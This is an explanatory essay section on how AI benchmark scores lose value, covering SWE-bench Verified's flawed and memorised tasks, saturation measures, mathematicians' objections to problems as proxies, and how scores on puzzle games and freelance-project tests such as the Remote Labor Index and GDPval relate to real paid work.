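SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, lost much of its value without any company choosing which scores to report. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that check it. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, and kept 500.

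In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

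The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests passed only if the fix included a function named "get_annotation", though a programmer could have solved the problem without it. Other tests checked for additional features, and in one case they covered three separate faults when the description covered only one.

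The 59.4% applies only to the tasks o3 had trouble with, so it amounts to about 82 of the full 500 tasks. If nobody could solve those 82 from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the best models' scores at the time. A model could score much higher only by guessing the missing details or remembering them.

The projects and their fixes are public, and models had evidently memorized some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned that the project had added a certain parameter in a later release. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning and might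 have given some away, though OpenAI checked the strongest cases for this.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of tasks had leaked in this way, so it is unclear how much of a typical score came from memory. The leaks aren't evidence of cheating, because developers have good reasons to train models on public code. Training on a project's release notes makes a model more useful to people who work on that project, but it also makes the model's score on the project's old problems a worse guide to how it would do on a company's private code.

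### How many benchmarks are saturated

Benchmarks also lose their value when the leading models' scores get too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks with the index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of the difference)

An index near 1 means the top five models are practically tied. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

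The count of 29 depends heavily on how they estimated the standard error. They treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 77% on a test of 10,000 questions, the usual formula puts the gap at about five standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. Their formula puts it at only half a standard error, which gives an index of 0.77. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count.

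Akhtar and colleagues point out that top scores on a valid benchmark may converge because models have mastered the task. Saturation therefore isn't necessarily a sign of gaming.

### When a field follows its proxy

Goodhart's law can affect the direction of a whole field. McCarthy thought chess tournaments had led AI researchers to neglect harder problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint about AI companies. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that they published it a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

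In their declaration, which one signatory posted online (Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*), the signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that if companies rush out one solution after another, much of this work won't happen.

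Solving famous problems used to indicate understanding for much the same reason that passing a driving test indicates skill. It was also an attractive benchmark because, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, outsiders can see that a famous problem is hard, while it may take decades to tell whether a new mathematical concept is any good.

The best reply comes from another Fields Medallist, Timothy Gowers. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on problems they can't solve. As a boy, he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered patterns in number sequences that made later lessons easier to understand. He disagrees, though, that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as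 a means to that end.

Gowers seems right about what mathematicians value, so a solution is more than a proxy to many of them. But that doesn't make it a good measure of understanding, because an AI-written proof is weaker evidence than a human one that anyone has understood something new.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, argues that long before AI companies arrived, universities rewarded people for the number of papers they published. If so, mathematicians helped create the proxy they now complain about. In the same piece, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that mathematical institutions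 can deepen human understanding while AI transforms research.

### Defences

How well a defence works depends on why the score is misleading. The table shows what we generally expect to happen to a model's gain if we retested the model.

| Reason for the higher score | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The company picked the luckiest version | Gain disappears | No gain |
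| The model had seen the answers | Gain mostly disappears | Little or no gain |
| The model practised that kind of question | Gain remains | Little or no gain |
| The model has more of the ability | Gain remains | Gain |

Retesting can't reveal whether anyone cheated, because that depends on what the developer knew and disclosed.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them. Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with hidden questions to be less likely to become saturated, but found no meaningful difference. The evidence is weak because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated. Secrecy also can't prevent saturation that comes from real progress, so the comparison is a poor test of whether secrecy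 prevents gaming.

Secret questions have other weaknesses. Developers can practise on imitations of them, as they may have done for ARC-AGI-2. The questions may also stop being secret after the first test. Singh and colleagues note that a company that runs its own model for the Arena can collect every request the model receives. A company could collect a secret benchmark's questions in the same way, unless it agreed not to keep them.

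New questions, like those in GSM1k, guard against memorisation better than against practice on similar questions. The Arena gets new requests every day, but training on old ones still raised ArenaHard scores a great deal, presumably because people keep asking for similar things. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, as in GDPval, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

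A shared harness stops companies from choosing favourable settings for their own models. On the leaderboard Zhu studied, one independent operator tests every model the same way, which makes the scores easier to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar arrangement, using 484 of the 500 tasks, though it labels the benchmark "Flawed". A shared harness doesn't show what a model trained on, and the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed that it can also understate what a model can do with better software.

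Benchmark makers can also replace a test. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI reports scores on the public part of that benchmark, so the leaks may well get worse as people discuss the tasks online. A replacement also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage what would lead them to revise or retire a benchmark. Makers who did this would be harder to accuse of moving the goalposts, because everyone would know the conditions before any model met them.

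## Whether high scores carry over to paid work

Benchmark makers can replace leaked questions and retire saturated tests, but we still have to compare each new test with something people want for its own sake, such as paid work. An employer who uses an aptitude test to hire people can later see how well they do the job, and the test is worth using only if its scores match their performance. Chollet wanted this kind of evidence for his puzzles in 2019, but no machine was yet good enough at them to provide it.

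### The employment test

Some people think that if we care about work, we should test machines on work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs do the jobs people ordinarily do. According to Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

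Nilsson later weakened the proposal. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, quotes him as saying that machines need only be capable of automating a job, even if nobody has used them to do it. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The weaker proposal doesn't depend on whether firms choose to use a machine, but someone has to judge what the machine can do without employing it. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. Those exams are also proxies, and the evidence that they predict job performance comes from human candidates.

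*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes another test, which measures AI by the money it makes. The test would be hard to pass by memorising answers, but a program could pass it with one lucky trade.

OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in an EconoTimes, 2026, article on GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores). By that definition, a score on puzzle games matters only as a sign of how well a system would do such work, so OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" needed evidence from the work.

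### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to Nilsson's test for work that people do at a computer. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on Upwork. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and what the professional delivered. The projects include architectural plans, video games, sound editing and data analysis. In one, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours.

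Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%, so they were mostly cheap ones.

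About 18% of the AI agents' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and simple interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues think many agents failed because they couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

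The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement this high can be expected even by chance when nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves and the decisions get harder.

The index also leaves out a lot of freelance work. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as well as physical work and some programming. The professionals who had done the projects also supplied the briefs, so the briefs contain what someone needs to know to finish the job, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

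Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, or 99, 51 and 50 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* publishes no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points. Fable's lead is far too large to be luck, while Opus and Astra are practically tied.

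Part of the rise came from changes in how the agents were run, so we can't attribute all of it to the models. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, with up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. These changes are a sensible way to find out what a model can do.

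The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with a model, and the result is a good example of a proxy that works for one purpose and fails for another. It adjusted the automated judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

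The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its scores for the new models were more than twice what they should have been. One reason is that the judge shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

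Mazeika and colleagues argue that high scores on the index would indicate something broader than skill at these projects. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs, which the calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues think an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general skills, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. This is the quick-probe assumption applied to jobs. It is more plausible here than for chess, because the projects have much less in common. But the argument depends heavily on the condition about overfitting, which a model trained on thousands of similar freelance projects might not meet.

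### Professional tasks with clear instructions

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. Among the occupations in each sector that people do mainly on a computer, they chose the five with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as legal memos, sales forecasts and care plans. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, although writing style can reveal the AI's.

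On GDPval in 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as a professional's or better 47.6% of the time. They preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, which was published the same month and also tests real work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while the freelance projects often require 3D models, video or sound. An employer asking whether GPT-5 could do real work would therefore have needed to specify the kind of work.

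GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, special software or talking to other people. It also gives the model everything it needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context, something employees have to do all the time.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When other experts looked at tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They called about 3% of these results catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. One such mistake could cost a firm more than it saved on all the other tasks.

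The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it but did badly at software engineering. Similarly, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index but behind it on programming. Dhar and colleagues' problem of how to weight the tasks therefore also applies to paid work.

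Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, that require a model to find the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, but they show how misleading partial credit can be, since a manager who receives two thirds of a good report still needs someone to finish it.

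### Puzzle games and freelance projects

For a few models, we can now directly compare scores on a proxy test with performance on paid work. The table includes the five models released between June and November 2026 that have published scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and the Remote Labor Index. The dates and ARC-AGI-2 scores are from ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score on the standard harness.

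| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 89.2% | – | – | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 90.0% | – | – | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 93.3% | – | – | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% | 41.3% |

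A model can get a nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games and still fail most of a broad sample of freelance projects. Astra and Fable 5.2 both got nearly perfect scores on the games with their providers' harnesses, which let a model keep its reasoning between moves, but Astra failed 79% of the freelance projects and Fable 5.2 failed 59%.

This doesn't mean that either model has less general ability than a person. The games compare a model with the median player, while the freelance projects compare it with a specialist in each field. Hardly anyone can edit a video, draw up a floor plan and design a ring to a professional standard, so an ordinary person would probably fail nearly all the projects too. MIRI likewise called Nilsson's test a bit "unfair" because no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

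The ranking is harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on freelance work and also on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but slightly worse with the providers' harnesses. This is little evidence that the standard harness is the better proxy. Two models give us only one comparison, and the two harnesses put them in opposite orders, so one was bound to match the freelance result. The gap with the providers' harnesses was also only 2.2 points, as one would expect on a saturated test.

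The five models form ten pairs. In eight of them, the model with the higher ARC-AGI-2 score also has the higher freelance score. The newer model has the higher freelance score in all ten, though one of those matches is partly luck, since Astra came out a day after Fable 5.1. Five models from two companies can't establish that release dates are always the better guide, and Fable 5's freelance score came from a separate round of testing. But the comparison suggests that much of what a buyer can learn about freelance work from ARC-AGI-2 scores is that newer models are better. The three newest models score within two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, but their freelance scores range from 21% to 41%.

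### How long a task a model can finish

Another way to connect tests to work is to ask how long a job a model can handle. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours. With tasks of many lengths, one can fit a curve such as

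P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for Epoch AI's capabilities index, but a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to do it.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

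METR's time horizon is based largely on software tasks, so it is itself a proxy when people apply it to other work, even though a measure in hours sounds like it covers work in general. It also depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

Longer tasks are harder for models in some kinds of work. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, though, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models still fail at transcribing music and testing real-time games, which professionals can do fairly quickly, but they can finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't give a time horizon for freelance work.

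If METR's figures applied to these projects, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of them, because half took a professional 11.5 hours or less. The best model completed 41%. The difference isn't huge, but a manager who planned a design project around the 27-hour figure could be badly disappointed.

As METR's title suggests, longer horizons are also harder to measure. Finding out how long a task takes people requires paying people to do it. Even with only one tester per task, a hundred 27-hour tasks would take 2,700 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, so those tests can't show how much further ahead a better model is. It also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which matters because much paid work has no answer key.

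### From finished work to value

Even if a model can do a task, a firm may gain little from it. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time an expert would save by trying a model once, checking the result, and doing the task alone if it wasn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert takes alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, which gives a total of 360 minutes. The expert would therefore finish only 1.12 times faster with the model's help, even though the model worked 90 times faster than the expert. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have needed 464 minutes, which is longer than working alone.

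If a model always did the task well enough but the expert still checked everything, the job would take about 114 minutes, making the expert about 3.6 times faster. To gain more, the firm would have to check faster or check less. Whether it can depends partly on its procedures and partly on the model, since nobody should skip the checks on a model that occasionally makes catastrophic mistakes.

The best evidence from paid work comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes don't seem to have been careless. But pull requests had become a target, so Goodhart's law is a reason for caution. Developers can raise the number by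 splitting the same work into smaller changes, and changes that do no harm may still not be useful.

A second study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

The gap could exist even if the extra code was good. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times faster while deciding what to build, testing and approving take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The 36% is only an assumption that fits the result, but the example shows that a real, large gain in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly points out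 that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

The shortfall in downloads probably has a different cause, which is that people have limited time for new software and a better model wouldn't give them more. One way to separate a model's limits from those of a firm or its customers is to imagine that the firm had hired excellent programmers instead. If they would also have waited for approval and found few new customers, the small rise in releases and downloads isn't evidence that the AI lacks ability. A corrupted file or an 8-second video is evidence that it does, because a competent professional wouldn't have delivered it.

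Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change how they worked. A factory owner who at first saw little benefit from electric motors would have been wrong to conclude that the motors were weak. Nilsson was therefore right to ask what machines could do rather than how many jobs they had taken.
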